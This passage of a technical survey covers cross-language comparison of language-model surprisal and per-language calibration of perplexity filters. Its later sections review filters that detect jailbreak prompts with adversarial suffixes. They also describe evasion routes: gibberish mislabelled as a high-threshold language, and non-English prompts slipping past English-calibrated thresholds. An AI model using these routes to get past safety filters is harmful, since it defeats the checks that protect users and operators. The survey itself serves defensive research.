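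Total surprisal over a whole sentence includes the opening words, which are harder for a multilingual model to predict because there is little context to indicate the language. Chang and colleagues therefore use the first half of each FLORES sentence as context and score only the second half. They split each sentence by character count, so the halves are nearly the same for every model.

They also assign each unknown token a probability of one divided by the vocabulary size, so that a model can't get a low total on a script, such as Tibetan, that was not in its training data.

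Chang and colleagues found that some large models predict smaller languages poorly. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, had lower surprisal than the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM in 20 of 46 languages. XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta with 4.5 billion parameters, had an average surprisal of 78.6 per half-sentence in the 73 languages for which they had the most data, and 183.1 in the five with the least. Small models trained on one language each had a narrower gap, averaging 76.9 and 130.5, so XGLM's high surprisal in the smaller languages is partly due to the model.

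Missing translations can also distort comparisons, a problem that *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) solves with a statistical model. Suppose a text has three passages, but the English version lacks the longest one. The surprisals are 20 and 30 bits in English, and 22, 33 and 110 bits in Bulgarian. English then averages 25 bits per passage and Bulgarian 55, which makes Bulgarian look more than twice as hard. On the two passages that exist in both languages, it is only 10% harder.

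Their model separates the content from the language. The surprisal of passage i in language j is

$$y_{ij}=n_i\times e^{d_j}\times e^{\varepsilon_{ij}}$$

where nᵢ is the amount of information in the passage, dⱼ is the difficulty of the language, and εᵢⱼ is random variation. In the example, Bulgarian's d is about 0.1 higher than that of English, since e^0.1 is about 1.1. The large surprisal of the third passage raises the estimate of n for that passage and leaves the difficulty of Bulgarian alone.

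Mielke and colleagues applied this method to the 21 parliamentary languages and to 106 Bibles in 62 languages. With models that read BPE tokens, the standard deviation of d among the Bibles was 0.076, so a Bible's surprisal typically differed from the average by about 8%. Switching to character-level models changed the rank of almost every language, though German remained the hardest. Comparing total surprisal avoids choosing a unit for the denominator, but the results still depend on the model's design.

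Because some languages had several Bibles, the study also shows how much the translation matters. The standard deviation of d was about 0.05 among 11 German Bibles and about the same among 11 French ones. It was only 0.01 among four English translations of the same news texts. A difference of a few percent between two languages could therefore come from the translators. In the GPT-2 results, the 1% gap between Russian and Arabic is not meaningful, the 11% gap between Arabic and Chinese is uncertain, and the gap between English and the other languages is far too large to be caused by translation.

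Translations might also be easier to predict than original writing, which would favour every language except the one the text was originally written in. Mielke and colleagues at first found that original sentences from the Parliament were about 3% harder to predict than translated ones, but most of their training text was translated. When they trained on equal amounts of original and translated text, the difference practically disappeared. A scoring model trained mainly on original web text might even have the opposite bias and score translated test sentences as slightly less natural than it should.

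### Fifty models in ten languages

*Apples to Apples?* tests the competing units on models whose training differed as little as possible. It uses 50 small models with GPT-2's design, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. The languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish. Each model trained on one language's portion of the same parallel text, about 20 million words, mostly from film and television subtitles.

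The study scored all the models on FLORES and compared each ranking with the feature of the text that might distort it. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Score | Feature of the test text | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | number of bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | number of characters | −0.81 |
| Perplexity | number of tokens | −0.93 |
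| Mean reciprocal rank | number of tokens | 0.89 |
| Total surprisal | number of bytes | 0.14 |
| Total surprisal | number of characters | −0.38 |
| Total surprisal | number of tokens | −0.19 |

The more units a text has, the better its score per unit tends to be. Mean reciprocal rank correlates positively with the number of units only because higher values are better on that measure. Chinese consistently ranked last in bits per byte and bits per character because its text is the shortest in both units. Total surprisal has no statistically significant correlation with the number of units. Six larger models, trained on about 400 million words each of Arabic, Chinese or English, showed the same pattern.

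The strong correlations are partly due to arithmetic. If total surprisal were identical in every language, bits per byte would rank the languages in reverse order of their byte counts, and the correlation would be −1. The experiment shows that, with matched training, total surprisal varies little enough between languages that their byte counts determine the ranking.

The evidence that total surprisal is independent of length is weaker. With only ten languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant, so −0.38 doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. Mielke and colleagues had many more texts and found that translations with more characters had higher total surprisal under character-level models, but the correlation was very weak under BPE models. Each additional character is another prediction that a character-level model can get wrong, while BPE's longer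 tokens offset much of the difference in length.

Rankings by total surprisal also varied more between test sets than rankings by the other scores. *Apples to Apples?* counts this as a strength, arguing that the other rankings are stable only because text lengths and vocabulary sizes are stable. This reasonably explains why rankings by bits per byte are stable, but it doesn't show that every change in the total-surprisal ranking reflects a real difference in skill. The models are so closely matched that a few difficult sentences or an awkward translation could easily change their order.

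### Different translations and multilingual models

The second experiment tests how much the choice of translation affects the result, using English news sentences with two independent German translations. Two more German sets combine these translations, an easiest set with the lower-scoring translation of each sentence and a hardest set with the higher-scoring one. English had a lower total surprisal than all four German sets.

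Bits per byte and bits per character were just as consistent but gave German the better score, presumably because the German text is longer. With perplexity, which language scored better depended on the translation, particularly for vocabularies of about 33,000 tokens or more.

The study tested how many sentences such a comparison needs by repeating it on 15 random samples of each of several sizes. The order of the languages was unstable with 1 to 100 sentences and stayed the same from about 500. The figure of 500 comes from one language pair, and two languages with nearly equal totals would need more. FLORES is large enough for most purposes, but a handful of translated prompts is not.

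The third experiment tests nine existing multilingual models on Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. BLOOM is the most revealing because its developers documented its training data. English makes up 31.3% of that data, Chinese 18.3% and Arabic much less, and there is no Russian. If more data leads to better predictions, BLOOM should do best in English, followed by Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

Only total surprisal ranked the languages in an order that matched the training data. By perplexity, BLOOM's best language was Russian, and by bits per byte and bits per character its worst was Chinese, the second-largest language in its training data. The versions with 1.1 billion and 7.1 billion parameters both showed this pattern, and the study reports similar results for the other models.

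The developers of Llama, Qwen and Teuken have not published full details of their training data, so for these models the study could only check whether the main training language ranked first. A language's share of the training data is also only a rough guide to how well a model should do in it, since training on related languages can help. Even allowing for this, perplexity misranks BLOOM's languages, because it puts Russian first and no plausible account of the model's training makes Russian its best language.

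### Shared meaning and unequal information

Poelman and de Lhoneux object to using parallel texts to compare languages at all. Parallel texts have the same meaning, they argue, but surprisal measures information in Shannon's sense, which depends on the wording, so two sentences with the same meaning can have different probabilities.

The chain rule makes the objection precise. If a sentence w has only one possible meaning m, then

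$$-\log P(w)=-\log P(m)-\log P(w\mid m)$$

The first term on the right measures how unexpected the message is, and the second measures how unexpected the wording is for that message. Suppose English has four equally common ways to make a request and another language has only one. The English request then has 2 extra bits of surprisal, even if the model knows both languages perfectly. The first term can also differ between languages. For example, a remark about Thanksgiving is more expected in English text than in Thai.

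*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* uses invented perplexities to illustrate how the choice of English sentence in the test set can determine whether Spanish or English looks easier. A Spanish question about playing chess scores 20, while the English version scores 22 when worded "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 when worded "Can you play chess".

Poelman and de Lhoneux tested this on about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions: two translations, and a paraphrase of each that changed the wording as much as possible. They scored the sentences with models trained on parliamentary speeches. They called the comparison for a sentence consistent if all four German versions scored higher than the English or all four scored lower. With separate English and German models, 47% of the sentences were inconsistent by average surprisal per token,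 and 50% by bits per character.

Averaging over the whole test set solved the problem at first. The four German sets had 2.09 to 2.20 bits per character, all below the English value of 2.27. Then the researchers rearranged the German sentences so that one set contained the easiest version of every sentence and another the hardest. The averages now ran from 1.82 to 2.44, with English in between, so German would appear easier or harder to model than English depending on which set was used.

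This is a worst case, because no translator would pick the most predictable of four versions 2,000 times in a row by accident. The sets as originally written all agreed, including those with heavy paraphrasing. But the experiment does show that texts with the same meaning can get different scores.

*Apples to Apples?* replies that paraphrases are a poor test because they often differ in meaning. "Can you play chess?" might be about whether a board is available, while "Do you know how to play chess?" is only about knowledge of the game. A translator has less freedom than someone told to change as many words as possible. The study's own experiment therefore used only the two translations, and total surprisal gave a consistent answer there even for the easiest and hardest sets.

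The reply is reasonable within limits, but the two papers test different things. Poelman and de Lhoneux scored paraphrases with surprisal per token, bits per character and mean reciprocal rank, all of which divide by the length of the German text, but did not report the paraphrases' total surprisal. *Apples to Apples?* scored total surprisal but left out the paraphrases, and acknowledges that including them could give the easiest German set a lower total than English.

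In the parliamentary corpus of Cotterell and colleagues, the German text has 17% more characters than the English. If the news text had the same ratio, the totals for the rearranged German sets would be about 0.94 to 1.26 times the English total, so English would still fall inside the range. This estimate is rough, and the actual lengths of the paraphrases could change it.

A harder problem is that languages may require different amounts of information for the same content. Mielke and colleagues point out that English almost forces speakers to mark whether a noun is singular or plural but doesn't require them to say how they know something. Other languages have other requirements. A faithful translation may therefore have to specify details that the original left open, which adds to its total surprisal.

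Cotterell and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form, which removes most grammatical endings. Finnish's score dropped from 1.05 to 0.79 bits per English character, while English's dropped only from 0.85 to 0.83. The endings clearly account for Finnish's higher score, but they may carry additional information, or they may be predictable in principle but too difficult for the model. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

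*Apples to Apples?* accepts that total surprisal reflects both the quality of the model and the information density of the language. It argues that this bias is better than one caused by byte counts, because it comes from the language and not from an engineering choice. That is a good reason to prefer total surprisal to the other scores, but it is still not a pure measure of how well a model has learned a language.

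How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. In the European comparison, where every model had equivalent training text, the hardest language had 28% more surprisal than the easiest. GPT-2's totals for Arabic, Chinese and Russian are 150% to 180% above its English total. Differences between the languages probably explain only a small part of that gap, and most of it probably comes from GPT-2's lack of training in those languages. A 10% gap between two well-trained models would be much harder to interpret.

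A naturalness filter can avoid part of this dispute. Its operator needs to know how ordinary text in each language scores, but not why, because a high score causes the same false alarm whether the model is weak or the language is information-rich. The greater obstacle is that users' prompts come without English translations. Total surprisal can compare languages on a test set of translated texts, but it can't put a Burmese prompt and an unrelated English one on the same scale.

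| Comparison | Suitable scores | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Two models with the same tokenizer, same text | all of the scores above except Information Parity | Both models receive the same context. |
| Two models with different tokenizers, same text | total surprisal, bits per byte, bits per character | The tokenizers lose no text. Untrained models may still have unequal scores. |
| One model, different texts in one language | bits per byte, bits per character | All texts use the same script and Unicode form. Total surprisal would penalize long texts. |
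| One model, several languages, parallel text | total surprisal, bits per English character, Information Parity | The test set has at least about 500 sentences. Gaps of a few percent may come from the translation. |
| One model per language, parallel text | total surprisal, bits per English character | The models have equivalent training text. The result still mixes model quality with information density. |
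| One model, several languages, unrelated texts | none of these without a correction for each language | The texts differ in content, and no translation supplies a common denominator. |

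## Setting a filter threshold for each language

Because users' prompts arrive without translations, a filter has to compare each one with other text in the same language. An operator can measure the bits per byte of ordinary Burmese text in advance, then flag a Burmese prompt only if it scores well above that. Parallel text such as FLORES-200 can supply some of the ordinary text, but the operator can't use it to score a live message.

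### The calibration procedure

1. Choose a scoring model that predicts the language well.
2. Choose a language identifier, a program that guesses the language of each incoming message.
3. Collect ordinary text in the language, similar in length and kind to the messages the filter will receive.
4. Score each of these reference texts in bits per byte.
5. Set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores. The 99th percentile aims for a false positive rate of 1%.

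Some large multilingual models predict many languages worse than a bigram model does, so they aren't always the best choice for scoring. Chang and colleagues trained single-language models for 350 languages, each with only 125 million parameters and at most a gigabyte of text, and these outperformed the large multilingual ones. An operator can use a different model for each language, because each threshold applies only to scores from one model.

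The exact rule for the last step comes from conformal prediction, a set of statistical methods that give error guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version for detecting outliers. Sort the n reference scores from lowest to highest. For a target false positive rate α, the threshold is the score in position

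$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the filter flags any text that scores higher. If a new ordinary text comes from the same source as the reference texts, its score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions among theirs. The chance that it lands above the threshold is therefore at most α. This holds even if the scoring model is poor, but it only limits false positives. A poor model may still miss most of the gibberish.

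An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between languages, so the operator applies the rule to each language separately.

### An invented example with two languages

Suppose the scores in two languages follow bell curves with these averages and standard deviations, in bits per byte.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.9 (0.1) | 1.6 (0.3) |
| Gibberish | 1.5 (0.2) | 2.2 (0.3) |

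An operator who looks only at language A might choose a threshold of 1.2. Calibrating on a mixed sample, with 90% of the texts in A and 10% in B, gives a threshold of about 1.98 for an overall false positive rate of 1%. Calibrating each language separately gives 1.13 for A and 2.30 for B.

| Threshold | Ordinary A flagged | Ordinary B flagged | Gibberish A flagged | Gibberish B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
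| 1.2 for both | 0.1% | 91% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 1.98 for both | almost 0% | 10% | 0.8% | 77% |
| 1.13 for A, 2.30 for B | 1% | 1% | 97% | 37% |

The first threshold makes the filter unusable in B, and the second misses nearly all gibberish in A. Separate thresholds treat ordinary users equally, but the filter still catches only 37% of gibberish in B. Gibberish scores an average of 0.6 bits per byte away from ordinary text in both languages, but ordinary scores are three times as spread out in B, so they overlap much more with gibberish scores. To catch 97% of gibberish in B as well, the operator would have to lower B's threshold to about 1.64, which would flag 45% of ordinary text.

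### Why rescaling cannot improve detection

A better normalization would not improve the filter for language B. For example, if the operator subtracted each language's average from its scores and divided by its standard deviation, the 1% threshold would be 2.33 in both languages, but the filter would flag exactly the same texts as before.

The same is true of any rescaling that keeps scores in order. Let f be a strictly increasing function, s the score of a text and t the threshold. Then

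$$s>t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad f(s)>f(t)$$

Every threshold on the old scale therefore has a counterpart on the new one that flags the same texts, so the false positive and detection rates stay the same. Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive constant such as a byte premium, and taking logarithms are all increasing functions. They can align scores across languages, but they can't separate gibberish from ordinary text any better within a language. In the example, a random piece of gibberish scores higher than a random ordinary text 99.6% of the time in A and 92% in B, and these rescalings change neither figure.

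In *DCAD-2000*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025) cleaned a corpus of more than 2,000 languages using perplexity as one of eight measurements. They gave documents in languages without a scoring model a default perplexity of 500. This keeps the software running, but perplexity can't help identify unnatural documents in those languages because every document has the same score.

Adjusting each language separately changes the order of texts across languages, because it shifts one language's texts relative to another's. If 90% of the ordinary texts and 90% of the gibberish in the example are in A, about 1% of all ordinary text is flagged whether the filter uses the single threshold of 1.98 or the two separate thresholds. But the separate thresholds catch 91% of all gibberish, compared with 8% for the single threshold.

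Changing the unit can also change how texts rank within a language, because the number of tokens per byte varies between texts. Here are three invented 200-byte texts in the same language.

| Text | Tokens | Total surprisal | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 40 | 200 bits | 32 | 1.00 |
| Sentence with many place names | 60 | 270 bits | 23 | 1.35 |
| Garbled letters | 100 | 300 bits | 8 | 1.50 |

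By perplexity, the garbled text looks the most natural of the three, but bits per byte reverses the order. This helps the filter catch the garbled text, but it also brings the harmless sentence with place names closer to the threshold. An operator needs samples of both unnatural and ordinary text to find out whether switching to bits per byte helps overall.

Changing the scoring model can also change the order. In *Institutional Books*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) computed perplexity for about 3,000 random pages from a collection of 983,003 scanned Harvard Library volumes, using several sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's multilingual model. The versions with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.782, meaning they put about 89% of page pairs in the same order. Simple models based on short word or character sequences also picked out the most extreme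 pages, but without those outliers, their scores had almost no correlation with Qwen3's. For a language like B, a better scoring model for that language is therefore more promising than another way of rescaling the scores.

### How much reference text a threshold needs

Churchill and Skiena measured premiums on the development part of FLORES-200, which has 997 sentences per language. With 997 scores and a target of 1%, the rule picks the 989th lowest score, which is the ninth highest. The threshold therefore depends on about ten unusual sentences, and a few awkward translations could move it noticeably.

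The true false positive rate also depends on which texts happen to be in the sample. Over repeated samples it follows a beta distribution, provided that no two scores are equal:

$$\text{false positive rate}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(l,\;n+1-l),\qquad l=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor$$

For a target of 1%, this gives the following ranges.

| Reference texts | Score used as the threshold | True false positive rate in 95% of samples |
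|---|---|---|
| 99 | the highest | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 997 | the 9th highest | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | the 100th highest | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With fewer than 99 texts, the position given by the rule is beyond the highest score, so the rule can guarantee 1% only if the filter flags nothing. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 texts, two more than FLORES-200's development set has.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests that about 1,000 reference texts are enough for most purposes, but its illustration uses an error rate of 10%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the actual error rate as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target error rate and n is the number of reference texts. With 1,000 texts, the standard deviation is about a tenth of the target at 10%, but nearly a third at 1%.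 Matching the relative precision of the 10% case at a 1% target would take about 11,000 texts per language.

When a filter covers many languages, some will probably get a bad threshold by chance. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the average over possible samples, while the tail of the beta distribution shows how often a sample gives a bad threshold. With 997 sentences and a target of 1%, the true rate exceeds 1.5% in about 4% of samples. An operator who calibrates 100 languages this way should expect about four to exceed 1.5%, without knowing which.

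### Reference text of the wrong kind

A larger sample doesn't help if it differs from what users write. Sentences in FLORES-200 are clean professional translations, while prompts contain typing errors, slang, lists and pasted code. A threshold set using FLORES-200 could therefore flag far more than 1% of real prompts.

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) scored web pages with models trained on Wikipedia. Some valid text, including chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, had high perplexity because its vocabulary was so unlike Wikipedia's.

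Many languages have little text for calibrating a threshold besides the Bible and Wikipedia. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2025) collected web text in 1,868 language-script pairs. In about 70% of these, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A threshold calibrated on scripture may well flag ordinary text, such as a question about a bus timetable.

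An operator who knows how the reference texts differ from live messages can correct for the difference by weighting the texts. Suppose half of 1,000 reference texts are encyclopedia passages and half are chat messages, but 90% of live messages are chat. Each chat text gets a weight of 1.8 and each encyclopedia text a weight of 0.2. Weighting makes the threshold less precise, roughly as if it came from 610 unweighted texts. It can't help if the reference set has no chat messages.

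Length matters because averages over short texts vary more. Suppose language A's reference texts were 400 bytes long and surprisal varied independently from one part of a text to the next. The standard deviation would then rise from 0.1 to 0.2 for 100-byte texts and to 0.4 for 25-byte texts, and the threshold of 1.13 would flag about 12% of ordinary 100-byte messages and 28% of ordinary 25-byte ones. Surprisal in real text isn't fully independent between parts. Short messages also have a higher average, because a larger share of their words has little preceding context.

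Calibrating on short texts causes the opposite problem. The 1% threshold for 100-byte texts would be 1.37, which would catch only about three-quarters of the long gibberish, compared with 97% for the threshold of 1.13. Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths solves this but multiplies the reference text needed. Five ranges in 100 languages, with 1,000 texts for each combination, require 500,000 texts. Some messages are too short for any threshold, and a filter would need another rule for them. Lowry-Duda and colleagues, for example, give no score to paragraphs of four characters or fewer.

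A filter calibrated on modern prose could also flag ordinary old text, such as a 17th-century letter that a student pastes in, even if the text contains no errors. The median score of the Harvard books falls from about 2.5 bits per byte for the 17th century to 1.4 for the mid-19th and 1.0 for the mid-20th, and English books alone show a similar decline. Poorer scans of older books probably explain part of the decline, but *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* attributes the high perplexity of old texts mainly to rare vocabulary, syntax and register.

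### When the filter gets the language wrong

A separate threshold for each language works only if the filter can identify which language a text is in. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label web text in 109 languages, line by line, and tested eight language identifiers on it. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if an identifier finds most of a language's texts and most of its labels for that language are correct. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, averaged 96.5 on an extended version of FLORES but 68.6 on the web text, though the two tests covered different sets of languages. The best average on the web text was 79.3, from an identifier that covers fewer languages.

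OpenAI's GPT-5, a general chatbot model, identifies languages less well than GlotLID. On a combined set of tests, it scored 91.8 in 76 widely supported languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5, but in African languages it scored 66.6 to GlotLID's 90.6.

In the invented example, suppose the language identifier mistakes 5% of ordinary B text for A. The filter would then apply the threshold of 1.13 to those texts and flag 94% of them, raising the false positive rate for B as a whole from 1% to 5.7%. Calibrating on texts grouped by the identifier's labels restores the 1% target for all texts labelled A taken together, but not for people who write in B. If their mislabelled messages are a small part of the traffic labelled A, the filter can flag nearly all of them and still meet that target.

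The opposite mistake lets attacks through. If the identifier labels gibberish from A as B, the gibberish faces a threshold of 2.30 and almost always passes. Gibberish doesn't really belong to any language, so its label may be arbitrary, and an attacker could search for strings that get the label with the highest threshold. GlotLID has labels for common kinds of noise, which could help. A realistic test has to run the gibberish through the identifier as well as the scoring model.

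Short fragments are especially hard to label. In the Harvard collection, only 44% of the duplicated paragraphs that the software labelled as Danish came from Danish books. Among those with at least 200 characters, the share was 87%. Many of the shorter ones were probably lists of Roman numerals, table headers or badly scanned scraps. When the software can't identify the language of a short paragraph, Lowry-Duda and colleagues assign it the language of the paragraphs on both sides, if those two match. A chatbot filter could similarly use the earlier messages in a conversation to label a short one.

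Identification errors also contaminate the reference text of small languages. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages in a small language and a million in a close relative. An identifier that mislabels just 1% of the relative's pages adds 10,000 pages in the wrong language to the original 1,000. Penedo and colleagues found that text from a related language sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. They filtered such corpora with lists of words that are common in the small language and rare elsewhere. Filtering the reference text in the same way would keep the threshold from reflecting the wrong language.

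Three kinds of ordinary writing don't fit neatly under one language label:

- **Dialects.** More than half of the web lines with conflicting labels in *CommonLID* involved different labels for Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian. Speakers of a dialect without its own label share a threshold with the standard language. If 5% of messages are in dialect and the filter flags 15% of those, it can still have an overall false positive rate of 1% by flagging only 0.26% of the rest.
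- **Romanized text.** Many people write Hindi in Latin letters. The Hindi word नमन takes nine bytes in Devanagari but five as *naman*. With a total surprisal of 9 bits in both scripts, it would score 1.0 and 1.8 bits per byte. Each script therefore needs its own threshold. *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (2023) built an identifier for Indian languages with 24 labels for native scripts and 21 for Latin script. Its test data had to leave out about 7% of the romanized sentences, because they were only names or annotators couldn't tell the language.
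- **Mixed languages.** If 60% of a message's bytes are in A and 40% in B, its expected score is about 1.18, even without any extra surprisal where the language changes. That is already above the threshold for A. The operator could score the parts separately, but each part would be shorter and harder to identify. Common mixtures, such as Hindi with English, are better off with their own reference text and threshold.

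### How corpus builders chose thresholds

People who collect training text from the web faced the same problem before it came up in security. In 2019, Wenzek and colleagues trained a tokenizer and a simple language model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. Each model predicts a token from the four before it. Perplexity varied much more in some languages than in others. They attributed this mainly to the size of each Wikipedia. The English model had 534 million units of training text, and the Gujarati model had 12 million.

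They therefore gave each language its own thresholds to divide its pages into three equal parts. Word representations trained on the third with the lowest perplexity scored 77.9 on a standard English test, compared with 62.0 for the third with the highest. In Polish the scores were 65.3 and 59.9. They kept all three parts because unusual text might still be useful.

Later projects used the thresholds to remove text. For ROOTS, the corpus behind BLOOM, native speakers of 13 languages chose thresholds by looking at samples of a few thousand documents, and the project reused these for the rest of its 46 languages. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *CulturaX*, found that some of these thresholds lay almost outside the range of the full data, so the filters removed practically nothing. For their own corpus of 167 languages, they set each threshold at a percentile of that language's data.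 They tested several percentiles on a sample of languages and got the best results by removing the 10% of documents with the highest perplexity.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of raw web text doesn't control the false positive rate. Removing the worst 10% of documents discards good ones if only 2% are bad, and keeps bad ones if 30% are. The share of bad documents probably differs between languages. *propella-1* (2026) compared web text in six European languages that had gone through the same pipeline and found clear differences in quality and commercial content, probably because the web itself differs by language. It recommends a separate threshold for each language.

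*BhashaKritika* (2025) instead used clean text to set perplexity thresholds for machine-written text in Indian languages. The thresholds started at the 80th percentile of the clean text's scores, which flags 20% of clean text, and the team raised them by hand where the filter was flagging good text. Flagging 20% of clean text is acceptable when more training text is easy to generate, but not when each flagged text is a user's question.

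No single way of setting thresholds has proved best for every measurement. Penedo and colleagues compared five methods by training 207 models in nine languages on the filtered text, though they filtered on simple measurements, such as how often words repeat, rather than perplexity. For one group of filters, the best method removed a fixed 10% of reference text. For another, it removed the same share as the English threshold does, and for a third, it set the threshold the same number of standard deviations from the average as in English. The resulting corpus beat earlier multilingual ones in 11 of 14 languages, but corpora designed by experts in a single language sometimes did better.

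Shen and colleagues combine perplexity with seven other measurements, including repetition and the share of special characters, and remove documents whose combination is unusual. Unlike rescaling one score, this can change how texts rank within a language, so it can better separate good text from bad. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, train classifiers to recognize high-quality text, pooling many languages because many don't have enough good text for a classifier of their own. The pooled classifiers matched or beat single-language ones for languages with little data.

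For the Harvard collection, Lowry-Duda and colleagues first planned to use perplexity but switched to bits per byte, which they consider less dependent on the tokenizer and the language. They used the smallest Qwen3 model to score almost all of the collection's 1.39 billion paragraphs, which took about 2,000 hours of GPU time.

Even when measured per byte, scores differed between groups of languages. The project had sorted books by whether a fast sentence splitter worked well for their language. The median paragraph scored 1.51 in languages where the splitter worked well and 2.08 in the others. A single cut-off at 2.03 would remove a quarter of the first group's paragraphs and more than half of the second's. The researchers suggest that the model may have seen less text in the second group's languages, or that the scanning software may read their scripts less accurately.

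They therefore advise against one cut-off for the whole collection and publish percentiles for each book. A book's own percentiles adjust for its language, subject and age. The project's ready-made plain-text version keeps only paragraphs between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their book, so it drops about a fifth of the paragraphs in even a clean book. It cuts at both ends because very low scores can also indicate a problem. The most predictable paragraph in the collection, at 0.03 bits per byte, is "General Electric Company" repeated over and over, and a filter with only an upper threshold would keep it.

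## How perplexity filters and detectors perform outside English

Researchers have tested perplexity filters almost entirely on English prompts. The closest evidence for other languages comes from detectors of machine-written text, which also apply thresholds to a language model's probabilities. These detectors flag text that is too predictable, while perplexity filters flag text that is too improbable, so the detector results only partly apply to filters.

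### Two filters from 2023

In one of the first tests of perplexity filters, Alon and Kamfonas (2023, *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*) used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 prompts with machine-made suffixes, 79 handwritten jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the prompts with machine-made suffixes had a perplexity above 1,000. Ordinary prompts in correct English generally scored much lower, but some other ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones with non-English tokens, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols.

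They compared filters by F2, which combines the precision p (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with the detection rate d:

$$F_2=\frac{5pd}{4p+d}$$

F2 gives more weight to the detection rate, because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

| Filter | F2 | F2 without the handwritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
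| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

Prompt length helps the classifier tell attacks from ordinary prompts because an attack suffix makes a prompt long, while most ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but none of the 23 handwritten ones.

A rough calculation from the F2 scores suggests that the threshold of 400 wrongly flagged about 250 of some 26,000 ordinary test prompts, or about 1%. The threshold of 1,000 probably flagged fewer than 50, and the classifier only one or two. The 1% rate could be quite different in real conversations, because two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from a single collection of instructions.

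*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* found many more false alarms. Its filters caught nearly every machine-generated suffix, but on average the plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The rates depended heavily on the scoring model. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the instructions with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco. The paper calls refusing so many users untenable and suggests passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

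Neither paper reports perplexity results by language. Alon and Kamfonas list multilingual prompts among the factors that should influence the balance between misses and false alarms, but did not test them separately.

### English thresholds and Russian text

GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary Russian sentences is about 9, so even the lower threshold of 400 is more than 40 times as high. To reach it, a Russian text would need an average surprisal of 6 nats per token, compared with the usual 2.25. Even random Russian letters might not reach it, since their perplexity would be at most 33 under a model that had learned only the alphabet. GPT-2 has also learned a little about Russian spelling, which would make random letters less probable, but their perplexity would still have to be twelve times as high.

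A GPT-2 filter with either threshold would therefore likely pass nearly anything written in Russian, and probably in other scripts that its tokenizer breaks into small pieces. This is an inference from average scores on ordinary sentences. It is least certain for scripts that GPT-2 hardly saw in training, because even the pieces of a character may be hard to predict.

The extra tokens can also dilute a suffix's effect on the prompt's perplexity. Suppose an English request has 25 tokens at 3.9 nats each, and a 20-token suffix follows at 10 nats per token. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 740. If the request is in Russian and takes 110 tokens at 2.25 nats each, the whole prompt with the same suffix has a perplexity of only 31. A windowed filter avoids this problem.

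Adding length to the filter also treats languages differently, because Alon and Kamfonas count length in tokens. Under GPT-2's tokenizer, Hindi takes 7.5 times as many tokens as English, so a ten-token English question becomes about 75 tokens in Hindi. A classifier that learned from English to let short prompts through might not let the Hindi version through. GPT-2 also gives no perplexity for the one-word reply "yes", because it is a single token with nothing before it, but हाँ, the Hindi for "yes", takes at least two tokens and therefore gets a score.

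*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes filtering by the number of characters per token instead of perplexity. Like obfuscated text, ordinary text in Burmese or Shan has few characters per token under many tokenizers, so a single threshold for all languages would probably misclassify it as obfuscated.

No published study appears to give false positive rates by language for a perplexity filter on prompts. The experiment would not be expensive:

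1. Collect at least 1,000 ordinary prompts in each language, written by its speakers and not translated from English.
2. Make an unnatural version of each prompt by scrambling its characters.
3. Score both versions with GPT-2 and with a multilingual model.
4. Apply the thresholds of 400 and 1,000, and then a separate threshold for each language, set on other prompts.
5. Report the false positive and detection rates for each language and range of lengths.

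If the inference about Russian is right, GPT-2 would flag almost none of the scrambled Russian prompts at either of the 2023 thresholds.

### Machine-written news in 18 languages

In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) compared their detector with two established ones on news articles in 18 languages. People wrote some of the articles, and GPT-3.5 wrote others from the same headlines.

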